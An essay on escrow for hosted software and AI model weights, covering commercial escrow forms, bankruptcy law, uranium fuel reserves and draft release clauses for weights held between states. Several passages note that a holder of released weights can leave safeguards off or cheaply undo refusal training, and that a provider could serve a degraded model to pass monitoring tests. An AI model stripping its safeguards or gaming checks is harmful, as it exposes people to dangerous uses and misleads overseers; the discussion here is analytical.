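Multiplying averages can also mislead, because vendors fail in different ways. Suppose half of the 100 customers had vendors that collapsed. Those vendors rarely object, so 95 per cent of releases go through, but they neglected their deposits at the end and only 20 per cent are complete. The other vendors are still in business but dropped the product. They often block releases, so only 45 per cent go through, but 60 per cent of their deposits are complete. The averages are still 70 and 40 per cent, but 11 customers succeed instead of 13.

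The two groups also need different remedies. Raising the chance of a complete deposit to 90 per cent would lift the overall chance from 9 to 41 per cent for customers of the collapsed vendors, but only from 13 to 19 per cent for customers of the vendors still in business. The second group would gain more from a contract that made objections harder, since raising the chance of an unblocked release to 90 per cent would lift their overall chance to 26 per cent.

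## Escrow for hosted software and AI models

When a vendor collapses, a customer with an installed program can usually keep running it while arguing about the source code, but a customer of hosted software has no copy to run. The customer uses the program over the internet, on servers that the vendor often rents from a cloud company. If the vendor stops paying for the servers, the customer may lose the program and its own records at once. Source code alone would not restore them, because someone would still have to set up new servers, install the program and load the data.

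### Accounts, passwords and data

Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021), a free American form for hosted software ("software as a service", or SaaS), puts the vendor's cloud accounts in escrow. Within 20 business days of signing, the vendor must give the agent the usernames, passwords, keys and login tokens for those accounts, along with the source code, system images and build documentation. The vendor must send new credentials immediately after any password change. It also copies the customer's encrypted database to a server the agent maintains, on an agreed schedule.

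Under one of Escrow London's British forms, the vendor deposits the code, the installation scripts and the database, but not the credentials. After a release, the customer rebuilds the service on its own servers, so it doesn't need an account that the vendor may have lost. This takes longer than under the American form, where the customer could take over a running service on the day it receives the passwords, provided the accounts are still open.

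If the vendor changes a password without telling the escrow agent, the deposited credentials become useless. The agent may therefore log in to check them, and may copy the vendor's servers and data to another account as a test. If a vendor keeps several customers' data in one account, a customer given full access could also see the others' records. The vendor would have to give the customer a separate account before it could safely deposit the password.

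The cloud company can also refuse access, and it has good reason to if the vendor hasn't paid its bills for months. The vendor has to obtain the cloud company's consent, but the American form makes the whole arrangement subject to the cloud company's agreement, and Escrow London accepts no liability if the cloud company withholds access.

The form requires the vendor, and any trustee, to consent immediately to the transfer of the accounts, but in a US bankruptcy a trustee who rejects the contract can decline to keep that promise. Section 365(n) may not help, because a cloud account is a contract between the vendor and the cloud company and does not look like intellectual property. The customer's right to copy the contents of the accounts is easier to defend, since those contents are mostly code and the customer's own data. The form also contains the present grant that customers need, in which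 the vendor "hereby grants" a licence to use the released material.

### Weeks without a service

The American form's release conditions resemble those for installed software:

- a material failure to support the product, which the vendor has not cured within ten business days of the customer's notice
- the appointment of a receiver or a similar custodian at the vendor's request or with its consent, or an assignment for the benefit of creditors
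- insolvency proceedings, with 60 days for the vendor to get rid of a case that someone else started
- the end of the vendor's business, or an end to licensing or maintenance in material breach of the hosting contract
- a sale of the vendor's rights to a buyer who does not offer similar protection within 60 days

To request release, an officer of the customer submits a sworn declaration. The vendor then has ten business days to object, and the agent has up to ten more to release the deposit, so an uncontested release can take four weeks. If the complaint is poor support, the customer must first give the vendor two weeks to fix it, which can bring the total to six. Faulty payroll software on the customer's own machines would keep running during that time, but a hosted program might be unavailable throughout.

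If the vendor objects, either side has ten business days to ask for an arbitrator, who decides from documents without a hearing. The arbitrator considers only whether a release condition existed when the vendor sent its objection, so a vendor that restores the service just before objecting can argue that none existed, even after a month's outage. That may satisfy a customer who wanted the service more than the code, but if the service fails again a week later, the customer may have to start the release process again.

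### What a usable model deposit contains

Most of the leading AI models are hosted software too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper on models with published weights, explains that an advanced model consists of training data, code and weights. Many supposedly open releases include only the weights, which is enough to run and adapt the model but not to reproduce it from scratch.

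A beneficiary that only wants the service to continue can do without the training data. It needs the items in the table.

| Item | What it does | Difficulty for an escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds | Nobody can reliably recall a copy after release |
| Code that runs the weights | Loads the weights onto processors and produces the answers | The developer may have written it for its own hardware |
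| Configuration | Sets standing instructions and how the model converts text into numbers | The files are small and easy to leave out |
| Safeguards | Refuse or block dangerous requests | The beneficiary may remove them |
| Documentation | Describes the hardware, outside software and known faults | It goes out of date with each new version |
| Hardware | Runs the model | The agent cannot store it, so the beneficiary must arrange it in advance |

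Escrow London's American form might cover a model's weights as materials "required to build the Product". A vendor could object that customers need the weights to run the product, not to build it. The contract should therefore name the weights and identify the exact file, for example by a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The agent could check the fingerprint without running the model. But to test whether the deposit works, someone must load it onto powerful computers and compare its answers with the hosted service's. This test exposes the weights to more people and machines than storage does.

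Hardware may be the hardest item to obtain. In a foreword to the report *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes that an openly licensed AI system can remain out of reach because the data, computing infrastructure and expertise are concentrated elsewhere. The same would be true of a released deposit. A government without a suitable data centre could store the files but not use them.

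A beneficiary that receives a model with safeguards may be able to use it without them. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the American developer Anthropic built Claude Fable 5 on its most powerful model, Mythos 5, and added safeguards for public use. If those safeguards are separate programs, a deposit of Fable 5 might contain the weights of Mythos 5, and the beneficiary could leave the safeguards off. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives only limited protection. Özcan and colleagues note that people with the weights can undo this training at little cost, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken it by accident when they adapt a model.

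### Are weights intellectual property?

Section 365(n) protects licensees of intellectual property as section 101(35A) of the Bankruptcy Code defines it, and the definition does not mention weights. If weights qualify, it is most likely as trade secrets. US federal law treats information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The weights of a hosted model fit this description well, since they are expensive to produce and customers see only the model's answers. Depositing them with an agent who must keep them confidential is consistent with secrecy.

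Trade secrecy can be lost. If a thief posts the weights online, they may stop being a secret, and the customer may then lose its argument under section 365(n). A failing vendor whose security staff are leaving is more exposed to theft than a healthy one.

Copyright would survive a leak, but it is uncertain whether copyright covers weights. The US Copyright Act defines a computer program as instructions used "directly or indirectly" in a computer to bring about a certain result, and a developer could argue that weights fit. The developer could also point to its engineers' creative choices in selecting the training data. The objection is that an automated process, not a person, sets the numbers by adjusting them to reduce the model's errors. The Supreme Court held in 1991 that effort alone is not enough for copyright. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a copyrighted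 work needs a human author. That case concerned a picture that the applicant credited entirely to an AI system, so a court could treat weights differently if engineers had worked to shape them.

The parties can improve the customer's position by describing the weights as trade secrets and including the code that runs them, which copyright protects much more clearly. A judge would still decide independently whether the weights qualify. If they do not, *Tempnology* should protect a licensee that already has the weights, but a customer waiting for a release could not rely on the trustee's duty not to interfere.

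A customer that only uses a hosted model may not have a licence to the weights. Its contract may give it only the right to send requests and receive answers, and a trustee could argue that this is a service contract outside section 365(n). The customer therefore needs a present grant that covers the weights and states whether it may train the model further. Escrow London's wording allows use only to continue the benefits of the hosting contract, which might not include further training.

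### When the customer changes hands

SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor on 14 August 2026. Cursor offered programmers a choice of AI models, including OpenAI's. On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying its models on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explained that its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control, and that it was giving the longest notice allowed. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, but it did not accuse Cursor of a breach.

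Escrow London's conditions would not have given Cursor a claim to the weights. They cover a vendor that fails, stops work in breach or sells its rights, whereas OpenAI was solvent and was exercising a contractual right. The SCL article's broader condition, for a supplier that stops support "for any reason", could have been met when the service ended. In that case, the escrow agent would have released OpenAI's weights to a company owned by a rival developer that OpenAI did not trust.

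Piksel had a similar worry when a competitor bought FilmFlex, but its contract did not let it withdraw on that ground. A model developer will probably insist that a takeover of the customer ends both the escrow and the service. The customer would then lose access to the deposit just when it was needed, though it could negotiate an exception for buyers that do not compete with the developer.

In the end, OpenAI did not cut Cursor off. It extended access on 12 November without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs.

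A release condition based on notice of termination could have given SpaceX the weights over a cutoff that never happened. A condition based on the actual end of the service avoids this, but leaves the customer with nothing to run on the first day without service. A contract could use the notice period for steps that do not disclose the weights to the customer, such as having the agent test the deposit and the customer reserve hardware.

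Cursor would also have struggled to show that it needed the weights. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of its user traffic, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts. A vendor might therefore ask for a release condition that applies only if the customer has no reasonable substitute, although the two sides could easily disagree about what is reasonable.

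### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department was worried that users could get around the safeguards, but Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

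If a customer with Escrow London's American form had complained in writing on Monday 15 June, the ten business days to fix the failure would have ended on 30 June, allowing for the Juneteenth holiday. The service returned the next day, so the customer might narrowly have had a claim. But it could not have received an uncontested release until mid-July, two weeks after it could use the model again.

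Anthropic could also have denied any failure. A contract may excuse a vendor that has to obey a government order, and Anthropic had not abandoned its business. On the day of the order, it said that its other models would not be affected, in a statement quoted on the software developer Willison's blog (2026). A shorter cure period would help a customer who cannot manage for two weeks without the model, but the vendor could then lose its secrets over an interruption that was about to end.

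The order was the bigger obstacle for a foreign customer. It required a licence for any foreign person to access either model, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), which cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. An American escrow agent that sent the weights abroad without a licence would very probably have violated the order. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so the agent might have had to keep its foreign staff away from the deposit. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI models.

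The government eased the restrictions in stages. In the week before 30 June, it allowed selected American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, while other customers still had no access. A condition that applies when a model is "unavailable" should therefore specify to whom.

### Who decides that AGI has arrived

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft shows how hard it is to base contract rights on a vague event. Microsoft, a major investor, had a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and OpenAI's own board would decide when the company had built one. The board could therefore limit Microsoft's rights with a judgment that Microsoft would have found hard to challenge.

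Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI first. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

An independent panel keeps one company from judging its own case, but it still has to decide what "most economically valuable work" means. The fixed dates make the agreement more predictable because much less depends on the panel's answer. An escrow could use the same approach, with an expert to decide whether a vague condition has occurred and a date on which the release happens anyway.

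### How quickly a deposited model ages

Developers also routinely withdraw models. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5 and an older model, o3, on its programming interface on 11 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Judging by the dates in the models' names, GPT-5 would have lasted 16 months and o3 nearly 20. Versions that customers had adapted with their own data would stop working the same day.

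Most escrow conditions would not cover this, because the developer has given notice and offered a replacement. A customer could ask for a condition that applies if the replacement is much worse or much more expensive. With OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini, the price of input quadruples and the price of output rises by 150 per cent, which a customer could reasonably call much more expensive. The case would be harder to argue for GPT-5, whose replacement costs 60 per cent more for input and the same for output.

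Google sometimes replaces a model without interrupting the service. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that from 1 December 2026 Google would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model. The customer's software keeps working, but the answers, speed and cost change. A release condition that applies when the vendor "stops the service" would not be met, even though a ministry that had tested and approved the old model could no longer use it. A customer like this needs a release condition that names the model version.

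A deposited model keeps its abilities but loses value as better models become available. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If that still holds, a deposit not updated for two years may be no better than a model the beneficiary could download for free. The estimate is old, and Özcan and colleagues say the evidence from later releases is mixed. A customer that has built its systems around one model may still prefer the old version.

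As a model ages, its vendor also has less reason to keep it secret, so the vendor may be more willing to release a model it no longer sells. But an old model that can help someone attack computer networks is still dangerous, even if newer models would help more.

The deposit needs updates to stay useful. Escrow London's American form requires a new copy after each release of the product the parties identify in a schedule. If the schedule names only GPT-5, the vendor can argue that GPT-6 is a different product. If it refers to the vendor's best available model, the vendor commits to depositing future models without knowing how powerful they will be.

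A vendor that loses confidence in the customer may also stop sending updates. When OpenAI gave notice to Cursor, it decided not to supply future models, partly to ensure that customers used its next model, Astra, within its terms. A customer can protect itself by making a missed update a release condition, with a short cure period, so that it can claim the last deposited model before that model becomes obsolete.

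## Drafting release conditions for AI weights held between states

No government appears to have put a model's weights in escrow for another, so nobody has tested a release condition for weights. But governments have negotiated release conditions for uranium, which is also useful in civilian life and dangerous in the wrong hands. Two uranium reserves, one in Kazakhstan and one in Russia, exist for countries whose usual suppliers cut them off.

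### Two uranium reserves

Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium. Enrichment plants can also make material for nuclear weapons, so a country that builds its own for fear of losing foreign fuel alarms other governments. Harvey's *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk* reports that supporters of a guaranteed fuel reserve hope it will remove this reason for building a plant. Weight escrow could rest on the same bargain, since a state that could count on receiving a model would have less need to develop its own.

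The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, decides on releases from both reserves. The table combines the IAEA's published criteria for Kazakhstan with Harvey's account of the Russian reserve in Angarsk, Siberia, and two shorter descriptions, the IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre* and World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place*.

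| | Kazakhstan | Angarsk |
|---|---|---|
| In operation since | December 2019 | February 2011 |
| Stock | 90 tonnes, which the IAEA owns | 120 tonnes, which Russia supplies and stores at its own expense |
| Release event | Exceptional circumstances disrupt supply to a power plant, and the state cannot get LEU from the market, another state or anywhere else | The state cannot buy LEU for political reasons |
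| Causes that do not count | None listed | Unpaid bills, technical problems, a breach of non-proliferation duties |
| Conduct of the recipient | IAEA inspections cover all its nuclear material, the latest report found no diversion of declared material, and the IAEA's board has no inspection issue before it | It has no nuclear weapons, has accounted for all its nuclear material, and the board has no inspection issue before it |
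| Who decides | The IAEA's Director General, who keeps the board informed | The same |
| Price | The full cost of refilling the store | The market price |

Nobody seems to have used either reserve. The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* carries a statement from the Kazakh plant that it had received no request since opening. Вологодская (2026) reported in a Kazakh newspaper article, *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений*, that all 60 cylinders were still in the store in January 2026. The IAEA's *Global Status of Front End Nuclear Fuel Cycle Inventories in 2023* observes that drawdown at Angarsk "has not been put to the test".

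A well-supplied market explains much of this. When Angarsk opened, an official of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, thought it very unlikely that every supplier would refuse a customer. Since 2022, European operators of Russian-designed reactors have had more reason to worry, and the IAEA records that most of them have built up their own stocks while looking for other suppliers. Those stocks include finished fuel, whereas the reserves hold uranium hexafluoride, which a factory must still turn into fuel for a particular reactor. Harvey noticed that Russia's proposal did not specify where that would happen. A government faces a similar choice between weights held in escrow, which resemble the reserves, and a lesser model that already runs in its own data centre, which resembles the finished fuel.

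The reserves are therefore good evidence of what governments will sign, but no evidence of how the wording holds up when a supplier contests a claim. The 2009 draft allowed release if supplies stopped "for reasons not related to technical or commercial considerations". Before the Kazakh bank existed, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's inspectors, objected in *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* that the Director General could not judge this because the agency does not know the terms of fuel contracts. Those contracts usually leave such questions to three arbitrators, who can take months or years. Goldschmidt also doubted that the Director General could confirm that a state had no other source of fuel.

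The published criteria now refer to "exceptional circumstances" instead. The Director General therefore has to judge how unusual the interruption is rather than why the supplier stopped, which is somewhat easier for an outsider. But the Director General would still have to decide whether a price dispute that halts deliveries is exceptional, and has to find that supplies are unavailable on the market.

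Goldschmidt also complained that the draft did not require inspections of all the recipient's nuclear material, but the present criteria do. He noted that finding no diversion of *declared* material does not rule out diversion of material the state has hidden, and the present wording has the same gap.

The uranium's location also affects whether a country can get it. Under the Angarsk agreement, the IAEA passes a country's request on to Russia, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL (2010), so Russia has to act during the crisis. World Nuclear News' *Go-ahead for nuclear fuel reserve* quotes the objection that a country refused fuel by other governments would be asking the same governments for it through the IAEA. The agency owns the Kazakh stock outright, which is better, but the uranium still has to leave a landlocked country. The Russian company Tenex handles transit across Russia under a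 contract described in World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*.

Weights are harder to control than uranium because a state that receives them can make unlimited copies, and inspectors cannot count copies they haven't been shown. This affects every clause below. A reactor uses up its fuel, and inspectors can count what is left. The IAEA can also forbid the recipient to enrich the uranium further or pass it on, and can check that it complies. Governments attached strict conditions to a uranium shipment that would keep one or two large reactors running for a few years, so they will probably want stricter ones for weights.

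### What existing proposals would put in escrow

In the most detailed proposal for escrow between states over AI, Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could hand money, other assets or AI chips, but not weights, to a third party and forfeit them if it broke a promise not to threaten its rivals' survival. They identify three difficulties, and each changes when the deposit is a model.

One question is when the depositor should get its property back. If the agreement fixes a date, the United States could wait until then, collect its property, and attack. Patell and Guest suggest using chips, because the United States could leave them abroad indefinitely and still use them remotely. Weights solve this more easily, because the developer keeps its own copy and can keep using the model while the agent holds another. Instead of a return date, the agreement needs a date for destroying the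 deposit, which a depositor will want to be early.

Another difficulty is how much to deposit. A sum whose loss would hurt a country today may be trivial once powerful AI has made that country rich, so Patell and Guest consider deposits that grow over time, or objects that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. A deposited model also loses value as newer ones appear, so the depositor has to keep replacing it.

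The last difficulty is that a country with overwhelming power could take its assets back by force, but Patell and Guest note that it would have to strike its adversary and the escrow at once, since the holder could otherwise destroy the deposit. A depositor of weights has nothing to recover and would want only to destroy the agent's copy, so the agent needs copies in more than one place.

The United States could put the weights of an American model in escrow as a forfeit, to be released to a rival if it broke a promise not to attack. This looks like a weak deterrent, because the rival would receive the files only after the attack had begun and would need computers, staff and time to use them. Weight escrow makes more sense between partners, as insurance against losing a service.

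The proposals that concern weights do not use escrow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* allows transfer to licensed bodies, which requires no proof of a release condition, but the developing state gives up its control on the first day. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes ways to hand over weights while keeping some control, which are relevant to supervised access, discussed below. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recommend that states without a frontier developer negotiate guarantees of access, alongside open models and shared regional capacity. Such a guarantee is a promise of service, and escrow could give those states a fallback if the promise fails.

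The illustrative clauses below borrow from commercial forms. They assume a depositor state, a developer based there, a beneficiary state that uses the model over the internet (the Service), and an agent that holds the weights and the code needed to run them (the Deposit).

### Insolvency becomes non-delivery

Insolvency comes first in most commercial lists of release conditions, but it is the least useful one for weights held between states. No bankruptcy court has power over a state, and a government that defaults on its bonds can keep its data centres running. The developer can go bankrupt, but a buyer may take it over and continue the service, as happened with Powin's battery software. If the developer is American, a release clause triggered by its bankruptcy may also be unenforceable.

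The uranium criteria avoid the problem, because they ask whether fuel arrives and ignore the supplier's finances. A clause for weights can do the same:

> A Release Event occurs when the Beneficiary State loses the Service for the period stated in Article 2, regardless of the cause or of the legal or financial status of the Depositor State or the Developer.

The depositor will object to "whatever the cause", since a beneficiary could stop paying, lose the service and claim the weights. Angarsk excludes unpaid bills for that reason, but an exclusion judged after the event runs into Goldschmidt's objection about contracts that the decision-maker cannot assess. The parties can shift the argument to before the interruption:

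> Non-payment excuses the loss of the Service only if the Depositor State gave written notice of the unpaid sum at least 30 days before the loss began, and the Beneficiary State neither paid that sum nor lodged it with the Agent.

The agent then has to check only a notice, a date and a bank balance. A beneficiary that disputes an invoice can pay the disputed amount into escrow and keep its claim while someone else decides who is right. The depositor could still invent a very large invoice, so the agreement would need to cap the amount, perhaps at a few months' ordinary fees.

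If the developer deposits the weights, its bankruptcy would again involve a trustee and the automatic stay. It is safer for the state to acquire the right to deposit the weights, then make the deposit under its own promise.

### Abandonment becomes a measured loss of service

Commercial conditions on abandoned support fail in two ways. Some depend on breach, and a vendor can withdraw without one, as STI did when it gave BLL three months' notice. Others use words such as "ceases to support", which leave the agent to interpret unanswered telephones. A hosted model has the advantage that anyone can test it from outside, every hour, and record the result:

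> The Service is lost on any day on which the Named Version completes fewer than 95 per cent of the test requests in Annex B. A Release Event occurs when the Service is lost on 14 consecutive days, or on 21 days in any period of 60 days.

The clause names the version because a provider may send requests to a different model without disclosing it. Counting days of outage within a longer period stops the provider from resetting the count by restoring the service for an afternoon. The test requests need to check the quality of the answers as well as whether they arrive, or a provider could avoid release by serving a badly degraded model. The agent should keep the requests secret and change them so that the developer cannot prepare for them.

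Claude Fable 5 was suspended for 18 days in June 2026. A 14-day limit would have triggered release of the weights at the end of 26 June, four days before the US government lifted its order, whereas a 21-day limit would not have. The right limit depends on how the model is used. A hospital system that cannot work without the model needs a short limit, but a translation office can wait a month.

The Kazakh bank also requires that the state cannot get uranium elsewhere. Depositors of weights will ask for the same, and the phrase "no reasonable substitute" would start a long argument. A test score is more precise:

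> No substitute exists if every other model that the Beneficiary State can lawfully obtain within 30 days scores below 90 per cent of the Named Version's score on the tests in Annex C.

Whether another model counts as a substitute depends on the tests chosen. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, about 60 per cent of the 28.5 completed by the leading American models. A state that relied on an American model to probe its own networks for weaknesses could therefore say that it had no substitute. Kimi K3 might easily pass a test of drafting letters, however. The assessors had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have found the gap smaller. Annex C should test the model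 in the form the beneficiary receives, on the tasks the beneficiary uses it for.

### Material breach becomes a short list of duties

"Material breach" is no clearer between states than in commercial contracts. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it includes the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose, a test that two governments can interpret very differently. If the escrow is part of a wider agreement on trade or defence, a government might demand the weights because of a tariff dispute.

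Where vendors' lawyers limit the condition to duties that affect the use of the software, states can use a list:

> Failure to perform a duty other than providing the Service is a Release Event only if Annex D lists that duty, the Beneficiary State has given written notice of the failure, and the failure continues 30 days after the notice.

Annex D should be short. It could contain the duties to deposit each new version within 15 days of its public release, to let the agent build and run the deposit once a year, and to leave the monitoring in place. The agent would have a record for each duty, and could confirm that a deposit was late without judging anyone's performance.

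The 30 days allowed after a formal warning resolve most of the objection to including updates in the release conditions. Without them, a beneficiary with other motives could use a clerical delay to obtain the weights, even though a late file does little harm and releasing the weights may do enormous harm. A depositor that values its weights can send a file within a month, and one that refuses for a month after a formal warning is probably preparing to leave the arrangement.

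### Conditions on the beneficiary

The uranium criteria devote as much space to the recipient's conduct as to the supply failure, whereas commercial escrow forms require little more of the customer than a valid licence and paid fees. The nuclear practice is the better guide for weights, because a recipient with poor security might lose the files to theft within weeks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states must keep the weights of the most advanced systems away from terrorists and other rogue actors, who could use them to make biological weapons or attack infrastructure.

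Goldschmidt remarked that the 2009 criteria contained nothing on nuclear security or safety. The IAEA now deals with those through the supply agreement, which applies its safety and physical protection standards to the uranium. With weights the check has to come before release, since nobody can improve the security of a file that has already leaked:

> The Agent shall deliver the Deposit only to the facility named in Annex E, and only if an inspection in the previous 12 months found that the facility met the security standard in that Annex. If no inspection took place within 60 days of a request by the Beneficiary State, the last inspection report remains valid.

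Under the second sentence, the depositor cannot block a release by delaying the inspectors. Relying on an old report is a drawback, so the parties might accept one only if it is less than two years old.

Drafters should not copy the nuclear criterion that no issue be "under consideration" by the board. Any government with enough influence to open an inquiry could suspend a release without proving anything. A clause that blocks release only after a dated finding with a named author is harder to abuse, though it allows release to a state under well-founded suspicion.

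Conduct criteria can exclude a state that an arrangement needs to include, as Harvey's example shows. Iran's enrichment programme had prompted many of the fuel proposals, yet Iran could not take part in Angarsk because the IAEA's board had found several violations. Rivals who want weight escrow to calm their mutual fears may likewise find that their eligibility rules exclude the state whose fears matter most.

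### Change of control becomes nationalisation or a new government

Commercial change-of-control conditions can open the escrow when nothing has gone wrong, and they seldom protect the vendor when a rival buys the customer.

Nationalising the developer is the obvious counterpart of a takeover, but it may change nothing for the beneficiary, since a state-owned developer can provide the same service. Ownership is also a poor measure of control. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department decided who could use Anthropic's models, though it owned no part of the company. A release condition that defined control as ownership would not have covered that. Defining control as the power to direct who uses the model would cover it, but the condition would then arguably have been met from the day the parties signed.

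Under international law, a state generally remains bound by its treaties when its government changes, so a new government has no legal effect on the escrow. It may matter a great deal politically, however, because decision-makers and their aims change. A promise that was sincere one year is therefore weak evidence about the next, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. But ordinary elections would trigger a condition that opened the escrow at every change of government.

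A request for confirmation separates a new government that means to continue from one that does not:

> If a State nationalises the Developer, or if a government takes office in either State other than under the constitution in force at signature, that State shall confirm this Agreement in writing within 60 days. If the Depositor State does not confirm, a Release Event occurs. If the Beneficiary State does not confirm, its right to the Deposit is suspended until it does.

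The 60 days come from the commercial assignment clause. An elected government that wants to leave will not trigger this clause, but it will eventually stop the service, which the non-delivery condition covers. The suspension protects the depositor from handing weights to a junta, but it does not settle which of two rival governments may confirm. If both sign, the agent should hold the deposit.

### Conflicting documents need an order of precedence

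Because of mismatched documents, FilmFlex went to trial and AGS lost its claim. States will have more documents to reconcile: the treaty, a technical annex, the developer's licence, the agent's terms and the export permits.

The Angarsk uranium reserve rests on two agreements. In one, Russia promises to supply uranium to the IAEA when the Director General asks. The other, between the IAEA and the recipient, sets out what the recipient must do. Neither is between Russia and the recipient. If the first agreement let Russia refuse on grounds that the second did not mention, the recipient would have a good claim against the IAEA but would not get the uranium. In March 2010, Harvey could not check whether the terms matched because the texts were not public.

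> Annex A is the only list of Release Events, and the Agent signs it. Annex A prevails over every other document, whatever its date, unless that document expressly amends Annex A and is signed by both States and the Agent.

The words "whatever its date" rule out Piksel's argument that the later document should win. Requiring an express amendment protects the depositor from the argument, made by AGS, that a loosely worded side agreement had widened AGS's access. The agent's signature matters because an agent that never accepted the list may follow its own form.

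Translation can also create conflicts. Governments often insist that the texts in both languages carry equal authority, in which case an order of precedence cannot resolve the difference if "material" has a stronger meaning in one of them. Numbers, dates and file fingerprints are less likely than adjectives to change meaning in translation, which is another reason to put most of the condition into an annex of measurements.

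### Export bans and emergency laws

Between states, the closest equivalent to the automatic stay is a law or order that forbids the transfer and is made after the escrow agreement is signed. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 with no warning and no contractual remedy. An escrow with an American agent would have given them a contractual remedy they could not use, because the order that cut off access would have bound the agent too.

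When a release is due, an export ban works much like a bankruptcy stay, since both override the escrow contract and expose an agent who ignores them to penalties. But no bankruptcy judge can lift a ban between states, and no equivalent of section 365(n) bars a government from interfering with the release. The government that imposed the ban decides when it ends, and it may be the party whose failure the escrow insures against. A stay also protects an insolvent company from all its creditors, whereas a government can aim an export ban at one country.

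The absence of bankruptcy law helps the beneficiary in one way, because states have no equivalent of the US prohibition on ipso facto clauses. They can therefore agree that a ban cutting off the service counts as a release event, and the words "whatever the cause" already cover such a ban.

Enforcement is the weak point. The drafting should leave nothing for the depositor state, or anybody under its laws, to do on the day of the release. This resembles the present grant of a licence:

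> The Depositor State authorises the Agent to hold the Deposit outside the Depositor State's territory and to deliver it on a Release Event. No later law, order or licensing requirement of the Depositor State suspends this authorisation or extends any period in this Agreement.

The depositor state would issue the export licence at signature, while it is still friendly and before the weights leave. Using an escrow agent does not remove the need for a licence. Harvey suggested that the IAEA's role might take Angarsk transfers outside the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, because those rules cover transfers between states. But the June 2026 order covered any foreign person, so it would have covered a foreign escrow agent.

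No wording in a release clause can stop a legislature from passing a contrary law. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may not use its internal law to excuse a breach of treaty, but a later statute can override an earlier treaty in American courts. If Congress prohibited a release that a treaty required, the United States would be in breach internationally while its citizens obeyed the statute. The clause works only if the escrow agent, its staff and its assets are outside the country that passes the law.

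A depositor has a fair reply to all this. It may discover after deposit that the model helps people attack hospitals, and will want to stop every transfer while it investigates. A limited pause gives it time without letting it cut off one customer for political reasons:

> The Depositor State may suspend delivery once, for no more than 30 days, by a measure whose terms withdraw the Named Version from all users, including its own agencies and nationals.

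The words "on its terms" matter because the June order restricted only foreign nationals, although Anthropic then withdrew the models from everyone. A clause based on the measure's effect might have been met by accident for about two weeks, even though the order's terms would never have qualified for the pause.

It is doubtful that any leading AI power would sign such clauses. Patell and Guest think the United States is currently very unlikely to give up sovereignty in the way their escrow would require, and a clause that disregards future American law would require a similar concession. The depositor is more likely to accept such a clause for a remedy that the depositor can reverse.

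### How sure the agent should be

No matter how precise the conditions are, the agent will sometimes be uncertain whether one has been met. It could release the weights when the condition has not been met, causing harm *W*, or refuse to release them when it has, causing harm *D*. Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the condition has been met.

If the agent releases, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*W*. If it refuses, the expected harm is *pD*. Release does less harm when

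(1 − *p*)*W* < *pD*

Adding *pW* to both sides gives *W* < *p*(*W* + *D*), so the agent should release when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

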